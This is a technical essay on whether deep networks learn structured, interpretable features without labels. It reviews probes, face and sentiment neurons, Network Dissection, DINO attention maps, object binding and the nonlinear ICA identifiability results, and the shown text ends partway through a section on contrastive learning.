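# Do Deep Networks Learn Structured, Interpretable Features Without Labels?

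## What is being claimed when a network is said to learn structured features?

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can turn raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into numbers that make later tasks easier. For decades engineers wrote programs by hand to measure edges or colours in an image, then passed the measurements to a classifier. Deep neural networks instead learn which numbers to compute. A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on some objective.

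A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. (In transformers, the design behind current language models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately.) Nobody assigns meanings to the neurons, but reviews of deep learning have long held that training can separate data into parts a person would recognise, without human labels. This combines several claims, and people often cite evidence for one in support of another.

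In a toy data set, for example, each image shows one square on a black background. An image is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. The images differ only in the square's horizontal position, vertical position, size, and colour, which runs from red to blue. These four are the latent factors, variables that helped generate the data but are hidden from the network, which receives only the pixels.

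### Training without labels

In supervised training, a person has labeled each image ("large", "blue"), and the network's error is how far its outputs are from those labels. Unsupervised training uses no such labels. The term includes self-supervised training, in which the targets come from the data itself. Most unsupervised training uses one of three objectives.

Reconstruction is the objective of the autoencoder, a network in two halves. An encoder f turns the image x into a representation f(x), and a decoder g turns that back into an image. Training minimises the squared error, summed over the training images:

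Σ ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning* that the network must be prevented from merely copying its input, because a perfect copy has zero error but extracts nothing. The classic remedy is to make the middle layer narrow. If f(x) has only four numbers, the encoder must summarise 12,288 pixel values in those four. The two positions, the size and the colour would work, but so would any other four numbers from which the decoder could work those out.

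Prediction hides part of the input. For a text with words x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the word that really comes next. Developers pretrain language models this way. The image version blanks out a patch and minimises ‖x_hidden − g(f(x_visible))‖². With half of a square covered, a network can fill in the rest only if its weights have somehow captured the fact that these shapes are squares. The denoising autoencoder sits between the two objectives: it receives a corrupted copy of the input and has to restore the clean one, and in most of the early experiments the corruption consisted of blanking inputs at random.

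The remaining objective matches two views of one input. Take two distorted copies of an image, v and v′, and a copy w of some other image, and minimise

‖f(v) − f(v′)‖² + max(0, m − ‖f(v) − f(w)‖)²

The left-hand term draws the two copies together. The right-hand term keeps different images at least a margin m apart; without it, or some substitute for it, the network could send every image to the same point. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, lists cropping, scaling, rotation and colour shifts among the usual distortions. If the distortion can turn a red square blue, colour no longer helps to tell which copies belong together, and the objective gives the network no reason to keep it. Whoever chose that distortion has judged that colour doesn't matter, even though nobody has labelled an image.

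Many networks go through a long training phase without labels and are then fine-tuned on labels. Their final weights reflect both phases, so a structured feature may come partly from the labels.

### Neurons, directions and probes

If a layer has 512 neurons, its representation of one image is a point in a 512-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a list of 512 weights, and an image's value along the direction is the weighted sum of its activations. For example, suppose one neuron computes a = p + q and another computes b = p − q, where p is the square's horizontal position and q is its vertical position. Neither neuron tracks either position alone, but a + b = 2p, so the direction that weights the two neurons equally tracks the horizontal position.

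"Feature" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four uses: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions), and a component of a circuit. The broad sense covers any property of the input that a network represents, whether in one neuron, along a direction or on a curved surface. The most common assumption is that the representation is linear. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the activation as a sum, Σᵢ fᵢ(x)φᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is the amount of it in input x. This sum can have more terms than there are neurons, which allows for superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

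The standard way to find a feature is with a linear probe. A researcher freezes the network's weights, collects its activations for images labelled with a property such as size, and fits a linear classifier or regression that predicts the property from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) defines its probe as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's activations, W and b are fitted to the labels, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Because the labels are used only to fit the probe, probing a network trained without labels does not make its training supervised.

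### Why anyone expected the factors to separate

Part of the claim concerns how many things a network can represent with a given number of units. The simplest code gives each thing its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a local representation. In this code, n on-off units can represent n things. A distributed code represents things by combinations of units, so n units allow 2ⁿ patterns. Ten units give 1,024 patterns, and twenty give more than a million. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about learning. Clustering, nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees need a number of parameters proportional to the number of input regions they distinguish, whereas a distributed code can distinguish exponentially many.

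If the squares are limited to ten horizontal positions, ten vertical positions, five sizes and eight colours, there are 4,000 possible images. A local code needs one neuron for each image, or 4,000 in total. A code with one neuron for each position, size and colour needs only 33, of which four are on at a time. This second code is a distributed representation of the images, since each image uses several neurons and each neuron serves many images. It is also a local representation of the colours, since each colour has its own neuron. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, "distributed" describes a relation between neurons and some chosen set of things, so the word means little until one knows what those things are.

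Twelve neurons would also be enough, because 2¹² is 4,096 and one could number the images in binary. The individual neurons in that code need not have any meaning a person could recognise. The counting argument is therefore a reason to prefer distributed codes to local ones, but not to prefer the readable 33-neuron code to the unreadable 12-neuron code.

Generalisation does give a reason. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their review *Deep Learning*, argued that distributed features let a network handle combinations absent from its training data. If the training set has large squares, blue squares and squares in the top left corner, but never a large blue square in the top left corner, the 33-neuron code still has an obvious pattern for the missing image, while the arbitrary numbering has none. They added the condition that the process that generated the data must itself be made of parts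 that combine.

Researchers expected depth to help because it lets a network reuse features. A feature in an early layer can feed many features in later ones, and the number of paths through the network can grow exponentially with its depth. Later layers can also build abstract features from less abstract ones. In the well-known description by LeCun and colleagues, the first layer detects edges, and later layers detect arrangements of edges, then parts of objects, then objects. They were describing networks trained with labels to classify images.

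Measurements on such networks fit the picture fairly well. Alain and Bengio attached probes along ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained with labels to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. A probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time and a probe on the last block 31% of the time, and the error fell at almost every step between. The labels act directly only on the final layer, so the steady progress before it is a by-product of training, but that training still used labels. They also probed a small digit classifier before training, and its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so some of what a probe finds comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

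The 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues contains one good example of a network learning structured features without labels. A network trained to predict the next word in news stories learns very similar vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, and for Sweden and Norway. Each word enters the network only as an index, which doesn't indicate whether the word is a weekday or a country. But LeCun and colleagues said they had not focused on unsupervised learning, though they expected it to become far more important in the longer run.

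Bengio and colleagues had gone further three years earlier. Light sources, shapes and materials interact in a photograph, and a shadow can produce an edge where no object ends. But the underlying factors tend to vary independently, and only a few change from one moment to the next. The researchers therefore believed that, with large amounts of unlabelled data, a network could separate these factors. Ideally, it would learn a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate responds to only one factor. An invariant representation discards whatever the current task does not need, but Bengio and colleagues wanted to keep as much information as possible and separate it by factor, since nobody knows in advance what later tasks will require.

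They presented all this as a hypothesis and wrote that the question of how to translate the aim into a training objective "remains clearly open". *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) later set out a proof that the task is impossible without built-in assumptions about the models or the data.

The reviews' other expectation was the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data, though they come as long lists of numbers, concentrate near a surface of much lower dimension. Pixel values chosen at random practically never look like a photograph, so photographs must occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The images of squares have 12,288 coordinates but vary in only four ways, so they trace out a curved four-dimensional surface. Averaging the pixels of an image with a square on the left and one with a square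 on the right gives two dim squares, an image that the data set does not contain. Bengio and colleagues also allowed for data that lie near the surface but not on it, or that form several separate pieces with different dimensions.

### Six claims in one

Someone who says that a network has learned structured features may mean any of the following about a factor such as colour:

1. The information is present: some procedure, however complicated, could recover the colour from the activations.
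2. It is linearly readable: a linear probe can recover it.
3. One neuron carries it, and that neuron carries nothing else.
4. The activations as a whole use few dimensions.
5. Training the network again from a new random start gives the same result.
6. The network uses the colour in computing its output.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar scale of six levels, from statistical encoding to an account that predicts how the network behaves under new interventions, and warns against assuming that each level implies the next. The squares show how easily one of these claims can be true without another.

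Information can be present in a layer without being readable by a linear probe. Suppose a layer has two on-off neurons, and a square is blue when exactly one of them is on and red when both or neither are. A simple rule always recovers the colour from the neurons, but a linear probe cannot, because no straight line separates the two blue patterns from the two red ones. The best linear probe gets three of the four right. In a real network, presence and readability can move in opposite directions. Each layer of a plain feedforward network computes its activations from those of the layer before, so information about the input can only stay level or shrink with depth, but Alain and Bengio found that linear readability rose. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout holds at least as much information, but nobody would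 quickly spot the lion in it.

A probe can also succeed by detecting a different property from the one it was meant to find. If every large square in the test images is blue, a probe for size may be detecting colour. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activations encode which word is present.

Being able to read a feature with a probe also doesn't mean that any single neuron represents it. If one neuron computes a = p + q and another computes b = p − q, a probe can recover both positions, p and q, exactly, even though each neuron mixes the two.

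Low dimension is the easiest of the six to achieve, at least here. The squares vary in four ways, so the activations that any ordinary network computes from them vary locally in at most four ways, even if its weights are random. The surface these activations form can still bend through all 512 coordinates without lining up with any of them. A lower dimension is also not always better, since a network that discards colour needs only three dimensions.

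Low reconstruction error doesn't imply that retraining will produce the same features. If the encoder ends and the decoder begins with a linear step, multiplying the representation by an invertible matrix R and having the decoder undo it can change the neurons but not the error, because g(R⁻¹Rf(x)) = g(f(x)). In a standard example from Bengio and colleagues, an autoencoder with only linear layers, trained without labels, finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, the classical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. But nothing fixes the individual weight vectors within that subspace or puts them in a meaningful order, so two training runs can find the same subspace and still differ in every neuron. A representation is identifiable if the data and the objective fix it up to some stated simple transformation, and the strength of that claim depends on which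 transformation is allowed. Even if two runs produce the same representation, it may not be interpretable.

The remaining claim is that the network uses the feature, which no probe can establish. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small counterexample, built by hand without training, that can be adapted to the squares. A network must answer "red" or "blue" and gives whichever answer has the higher score. The score for red is always 0. The score for blue is −2 when the square is red and −1 when it is blue. The colour can always be read from the score for blue, yet the network answers "red" every time.

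To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the activations along that feature's direction and check whether the output changes as expected. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 case in which researchers amplified a component that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model pretrained on text and then fine-tuned, and the model's output kept returning to the bridge. All six claims matter to interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations, because together they determine whether people can inspect a model's workings in terms they understand. The last claim matters especially, because a monitor built on the blue score would name the right colour every time but would not help predict the network's answer.

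## Do recognisable features appear when no labels are given?

They do, and the first well-known case needed only one layer. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, cut ten photographs of natural scenery into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and searched for 192 small patterns that would add up to any patch. If I is a patch, φᵢ one of the patterns and aᵢ the amount of that pattern in the patch, the method minimises

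Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ log(1 + (aᵢ/σ)²)

where λ and σ are constants. The left-hand term, summed over pixels, is an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The right-hand term makes it expensive to use many patterns at once. With σ = 1, a single amount of 2 costs log 5, about 1.6. Two amounts of √2 have the same total squared size but cost 2 log 3, about 2.2.

After training on about 400,000 image patches, the great majority of the patterns had become short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and width. They look much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, though the cells prefer somewhat longer ones. Principal component analysis instead gives patterns that spread across the whole patch, and it gives nearly the same ones for random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Olshausen and Field also tested their method on artificial images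 built from known parts, and it recovered the parts. So a preference for sparse codes can be enough to reveal real structure in the data. But their model was linear, and edges are among the simplest features a person could recognise.

Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, later trained autoencoders with many layers and a narrow one in the middle. Gradient descent had worked well on such networks only when the starting weights were close to a good solution, and they found a way to produce such weights. They called the last phase of training "fine-tuning", but its target was still the input itself, not labels. The resulting codes worked much better than principal components for reducing the dimension of data. This result concerns the code as a whole, and would hold even if no single neuron represented anything recognisable.

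In 2009 Lee, Grosse, Ranganath and Ng reported the familiar progression from edges to parts to objects in a network trained without labels. They used a convolutional deep belief network, a stack of layers in which each layer learns to model the output of the one below. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) objected that this network's face detector had needed some supervision, because its training images were aligned and came from one selected category. This matters because a network trained only on centred faces has little else to learn.

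### How to establish a face neuron

Le and colleagues wanted to avoid that sorting. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, and a standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches they sampled from the frames. They trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder with a billion weights on 1,000 machines for three days. The objective again combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, but this penalty applied to groups of neurons, which encourages the neurons in a group to respond to variations on one pattern.

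They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images: 13,026 faces, and random ImageNet photographs for the rest. For each neuron they found the lowest and highest activation, tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between and kept the best accuracy. They ran the same kind of test for human bodies and cat faces. These are the accuracies of the best detector that each method produced:

| Method | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
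|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Same network, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| K-means, one layer | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Trained network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a neuron responds to, so the researchers also looked at the images that activated the best face neuron most strongly. They picked the 48 test images with the highest activations. They also started with an arbitrary image and adjusted its pixels by gradient steps, holding the image's overall magnitude fixed, until the neuron's output stopped rising. Both methods produced faces. In the most convincing check, they removed every training frame in which the face detector found a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron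 then reached only 72.5% accuracy, so most of the original neuron's skill came from the faces in the videos.

Le and colleagues chose the best of a great many neurons, and its threshold, using the same images they scored it on, which normally inflates a result. Luck can't have added much to the 81.7%, though. Non-faces outnumber faces almost two to one in the test set, so a neuron with no relation to faces would nearly always lose accuracy by classifying images as faces, and with 37,000 images a large fluke is unlikely. The untrained network is a better guide to the effect of selection, because its best neuron was chosen the same way. That neuron reached 67.0%, so training added almost 15 points. Plain templates are a harder comparison. Le and colleagues cut 100,000 random patches out of the training images and compared each with the test images. The best patch reached 74.0%, which leaves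 less than 8 points for anything more sophisticated than a template.

All the faces in the test set came from one collection of photographs and all the distractors from another, so a neuron could raise its score by detecting differences in style between the collections. The test for bodies drew both the body images and the distractors from a single collection, and the trained network still beat the untrained one by 10 points.

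The face neuron is real, though it gets nearly one image in five wrong. But the headline result describes only the best neuron in a huge set, and it would have been the same if none of the others had learned anything recognisable.

The middle rows of the table include k-means, which sorts patches into clusters and describes a new patch by how close it is to each cluster's centre. It has no hierarchy, yet on faces it matched a three-layer autoencoder and beat a six-layer one. Coates, Ng and Lee reported in 2011 that features from a single layer of k-means rivalled those of deep unsupervised networks at classifying images. These results count against the idea that recognisable features emerge because of depth. Le's network was also deep, but it pooled neighbouring neurons and normalised contrast too, and removing the normalisation alone lowered its score on faces by 3 points.

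Le and colleagues also reported an often-quoted 15.8% accuracy on 22,000 ImageNet categories, but that was after they fine-tuned the network with labels. The same network without unsupervised pretraining reached 13.6%.

### The sentiment neuron

A language model provided a cleaner case. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without sentiment labels. The network reads one byte of text at a time, updates a running summary of 4,096 numbers and predicts the next byte.

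After training, Radford and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the network's 4,096 units on several labelled data sets. They compared how much each unit contributed and found one that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test set correctly, slightly better than a strong supervised method based on word sequences (91.87%). A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

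The small gap of 0.58 points means that the other 4,095 units add little once the classifier has the sentiment unit. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* takes the gap to suggest that this one unit holds almost everything the network knows about sentiment. That goes a little too far, because the other units could still hold a second copy of the same information. To find out, one would have to delete the sentiment unit and fit the classifier again.

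This result is stronger than the face neuron because Radford and colleagues also showed that the network uses the feature to produce its output. When they held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews, the reviews came out positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones contained a cheerful sentence.

The choice of data helped, as it had with the aligned faces. Radford and colleagues wanted a good representation of sentiment, so they picked product reviews, and one of the main ways these differ is in whether the customer is happy. The same network did worse than earlier unsupervised methods at judging how closely two sentences are related in meaning, a task with sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

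### Counting the detectors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) surveyed every unit in a layer instead of searching for one particular feature. They studied convolutional networks, where each unit applies one filter at every position and so produces a map of activations. For comparison, they assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of these concepts were marked pixel by pixel.

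For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marks the regions above that level. If M is the marked region in an image and L is the region that people labelled with some concept, the overlap score is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

with both sums running over the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04, and a layer's result is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

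The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. But a unit that marks so little of each image can't score high on a large object. For a concept that covers 5% of all pixels, even a unit whose marked pixels all fall on the concept would only score about 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

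They used the method to test whether individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in activation space. They took the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained to recognise scenes, and applied a random rotation to its 256 units. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. At least in this network, then, concepts tend to line up with single neurons. The network was trained with labels, however, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true without them.

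Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet-style networks trained with labels to ones trained without them on ten tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, adding colour to grey photographs, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a picture. The label-trained networks had many more distinct detectors, and training on labelled scenes produced the largest number. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few for objects. Some did have object detectors, which makes sense given their tasks. The sound network had units for cars and heads, and the puzzle network had one for heads. The colouring network, whose inputs had no colour, had almost no colour detectors.

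Bau and colleagues suggested that units come to represent whatever the task requires. If so, the self-supervised networks may have done poorly in 2017 more because of training tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles than because they had no labels.

### Object outlines in vision transformers

That suspicion gained support in 2021 with DINO, a training method from Facebook. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, applied it to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by a vector. DINO trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the student's own. The two receive different crops of the same image, x and x′, and training minimises

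−Σₖ P_teacher(x)ₖ log P_student(x′)ₖ

where k runs over output categories to which nobody has given a meaning. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones, so the student's output for a dog's ear has to match the teacher's output for most of the dog. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from settling on one constant answer.

The outlines appear in the attention maps. Besides the patches, the transformer has a vector called the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) gives the class token's affinity for patch j as q · kⱼ, where the network computes q from the class token and kⱼ from the patch. A softmax turns these affinities into weights that sum to 1. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads". Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together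 held 60% of the weight in a head and compared them with outlines that people had drawn around objects. On the overlap measure that Bau and colleagues used, multiplied by 100, a small transformer scored 45.9 after DINO training, 27.3 after training with labels, and 22.0 with random weights.

These figures are for the best head, but the last layer has only six heads, so selection matters far less than it did for the face neuron. The label-trained network barely beat the random one. That looks like a reversal of the 2017 result, though the two studies measured different things. A Network Dissection detector has to match a named concept, whereas DINO's mask only has to separate an object from its background, without identifying the object.

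Later studies weakened the idea that labels prevent such outlines. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared attention maps layer by layer and confirmed that label-trained networks do much worse than self-supervised ones in the late layers, as does CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. In the early and middle layers, the gap was smaller. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) found clear outlines in a differently designed transformer after ordinary training with labels. According to *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), stray patches that attract attention for no visible reason cause much of the mess in the maps of CLIP and of DeiT III, a label-trained transformer. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, has fewer of these patches. A messy attention map is therefore weak evidence that a network has no information about objects.

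In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the method up to almost 7 billion weights and used the patch vectors instead of the attention maps. In one test, an untrained algorithm groups similar patches, and the score is the percentage of images in which it correctly locates an object. In the other, a linear probe assigns each patch to a category such as "wall" or "car", and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions.

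| Network | Training | Locating objects (VOC 2007) | Linear probe (ADE20k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small | images only | 61.1 | not given |
| DINOv2 | images only | 55.6 | 49.5 |
| Web-DINO | images only | 26.1 | 42.7 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | images with text | 20.5 | 42.7 |
| PEcore | images with text | 14.2 | 38.9 |

DINOv3 locates objects much better than the networks that learned from text. Training without labels is not enough to explain this lead, because Web-DINO also trained without labels and is about as large as DINOv3, yet it locates objects hardly better than SigLIP 2, which learned from text.

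Part of what DINOv3 adds is a repair. Siméoni and colleagues found that as training went on, the network kept getting better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 steps its patch vectors got worse at segmentation. In the largest network they ended up below their early level. The cure was a penalty

‖X Xᵀ − X₀ X₀ᵀ‖²

where X holds the patch vectors of the current network and X₀ those of an earlier snapshot. It lets the vectors themselves move but keeps the similarities between patches as they were. With the best version of the penalty, the probe's score on ADE20k rose from 50.3 to 55.7. So the training objective did not protect the recognisable structure: left alone, it wore that structure away while the network improved by another measure.

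The repair uses no labels, but people chose which snapshot to preserve, and they relied on labelled benchmarks to tell good snapshots from bad ones. People also shaped the data. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram pictures and reduced them to 1.7 billion by automatic clustering and balancing. They then added pictures similar to those in existing research data sets, and gave a tenth of the training steps to ImageNet, where most photographs have one main object.

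### Does the network represent objects or something close to them?

An outline around the main object in a photograph could come from information about which patches belong together, or from something cruder. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with probes that take the vectors x and y of two patches and estimate the probability that both lie on the same object. A probe that adds up a separate score for each patch does poorly because it can't compare them. A quadratic probe, xᵀWy + b, works much better.

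The quadratic probe was right 90.2% of the time on a large DINOv2 network, 84.2% on a label-trained transformer and 82.9% on CLIP, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". On MAE, which learns without labels by filling in hidden patches, it reached only 76.3%. Yet *Teaching Matters* had found MAE's attention maps about as good as DINO's at outlining objects. A network can apparently attend to the right region without its patch vectors encoding which patches go together, so whether it "finds objects" depends on whether one examines its attention maps or its patch vectors. Li and colleagues also found that removing the same-object signal from the activations hurt performance on other tasks, which suggests the networks use it.

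Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, then took the 90% apart. Two random patches from one object are usually close together, and a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Among pairs that really do share an object, the probability that the probe links them falls with their distance d roughly as

P = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on one data set, it drops from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. Accuracy on same-object pairs is 97.5% for objects of two to four patches and 61.6% for the largest objects. The probe also confuses two objects of the same kind 12 to 13 points more often than two of different kinds, about twice the gap that plain similarity between patches would produce.

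Much of what looked like a representation of objects is therefore a mixture of "nearby" and "same sort of thing". This is still structure learned without labels, but it isn't quite the feature its name suggests, and a two-digit accuracy figure didn't show the difference.

These results are good evidence that recognisable features can appear without labels. Edges, faces, sentiment and rough object outlines all did, and for faces and outlines the comparison with random weights rules out the architecture as the main cause. It is less clear how common such features are. Bau and colleagues found that human raters agreed on interpretations for 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but that network was trained with labels, and none of the label-free studies offers a comparable count. The overlap method also credits each unit with only its best-matching concept, so a polysemantic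 neuron that responds to both dogs and trains would be recorded as a detector for just one of them.

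## Can unlabelled data determine the true factors behind it?

Not without further assumptions, and two factors are enough to show why. Suppose the toy squares vary only in horizontal position, s₁, and size, s₂. The two are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

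The joint density of s₁ and s₂ depends only on s₁² + s₂², which equals u₁² + u₂². So u₁ and u₂ are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. A decoder could take u₁ and u₂ as its inputs, compute the position and size from them, and draw the square. Both pairs produce the same images, equally often. But moving a square to the right without resizing it changes both u₁ and u₂, and a network cannot determine from any number of unlabelled images which pair is position and size.

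For linear mixtures, this problem arises only with Gaussian factors. Suppose instead that position and size are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square, which the 45-degree turn makes into a diamond. Now u₁ and u₂ depend on each other, because when u₁ is near its maximum, at a corner of the diamond, u₂ must be near 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for axes along which the data are independent. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates the theorem Comon proved in 1994: if the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one factor is Gaussian, ICA recovers the factors up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) also explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that the rotation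 of Gaussian factors is unidentifiable, and that non-Gaussianity removes the ambiguity.

Photographs are not linear mixtures of their factors, though, and when the mixing can be nonlinear, the ambiguity returns for factors of any distribution. Suppose a square's position and size are independent, and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can transform each value so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and transform the results back so that each is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A square with position 0.5 and size 0.5 keeps those values. If it moves to position 0.9 without changing size, its new coordinates are 0.82 and 0.18. These coordinates are as independent and evenly spread as the originals, but both changed when only the position did.

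Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; fuller journal version 1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Their construction takes any two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and builds a function of both that is independent of x₁. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, the construction keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with the share of images with the same x₁ in which the second pixel is darker. This share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any raw pixel could count as one of the underlying factors.

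### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If z consists of two or more independent factors, with density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ), there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

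The proof uses the same steps as the example with 0.82 and 0.18. Each factor's cumulative distribution turns it into a uniform variable, and the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution turns that into a Gaussian variable. An orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries then mixes all the coordinates, and the first two steps are reversed. There are infinitely many such matrices, including those of the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 with suitable non-zero entries.

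Suppose some method has found a perfectly disentangled representation of the squares. In another possible world, the true factors are f(z) and the same images occur with the same frequencies, but the same representation is completely entangled. The method receives identical data in both worlds, so its representation can't be disentangled in both.

The theorem applies to every unsupervised method, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of data. It covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. It rules out only guarantees for arbitrary data, so a method may still succeed on particular data, by luck or design, if it is biased towards some solutions over others and the data is such that the bias leads to the true one. *Challenging Common Assumptions* therefore tests how well the biases of existing methods work, using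 more than 12,000 trained models.

An older paper, *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture*, reports approximately recovering the source images from a real mixture, even though that problem also had infinitely many wrong answers in theory. The nonlinearity was moderate, and the method favoured smooth solutions.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

One remedy is to use more information than separate images provide. In a video, for example, the square might move around a lot for a while and barely change size, then stay almost still while its size varies. Suppose the variances of position and size are 4 and 1 in the first stretch and 1 and 4 in the second. The covariance of the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ is half the difference between the variances, which gives −1.5 in the first stretch and +1.5 in the second. These values cancel over the whole video, but we can detect the rotation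 by looking at each stretch separately, because only the original axes are uncorrelated in both.

In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen says that a 2016 method he developed with Morioka was his first for nonlinear ICA with a proof of identifiability. The method relied on the time structure of the factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* generalises the idea to any side information u, such as the time at which a frame was recorded. A network learns to tell real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u comes from another example. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent once u is known, and that u affects their distributions strongly and in sufficiently varied ways. Under these assumptions, and with infinite data, the network's hidden units recover the factors individually, each up to an invertible rescaling that may be nonlinear. Khemakhem and colleagues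 later proved a related result for variational autoencoders, which are autoencoders with a probabilistic representation. These theorems allow u to be a class label, but training then relies on human labels, which it doesn't when u is a time index.

Another remedy is to restrict how factors can produce data. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that the factors can be recovered, up to order and individual rescaling, if the mixing function meets certain conditions, chiefly sparsity in which factors influence which measurements. This requires no side information, but someone has to know that the real mixing function meets the conditions.

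Contrastive learning, which matches two views of one input, gets its extra information from the pairs. Its usual loss for an image x and a second view x′ is

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) / Σₖ exp(f(x)·f(xₖ)/τ) ]

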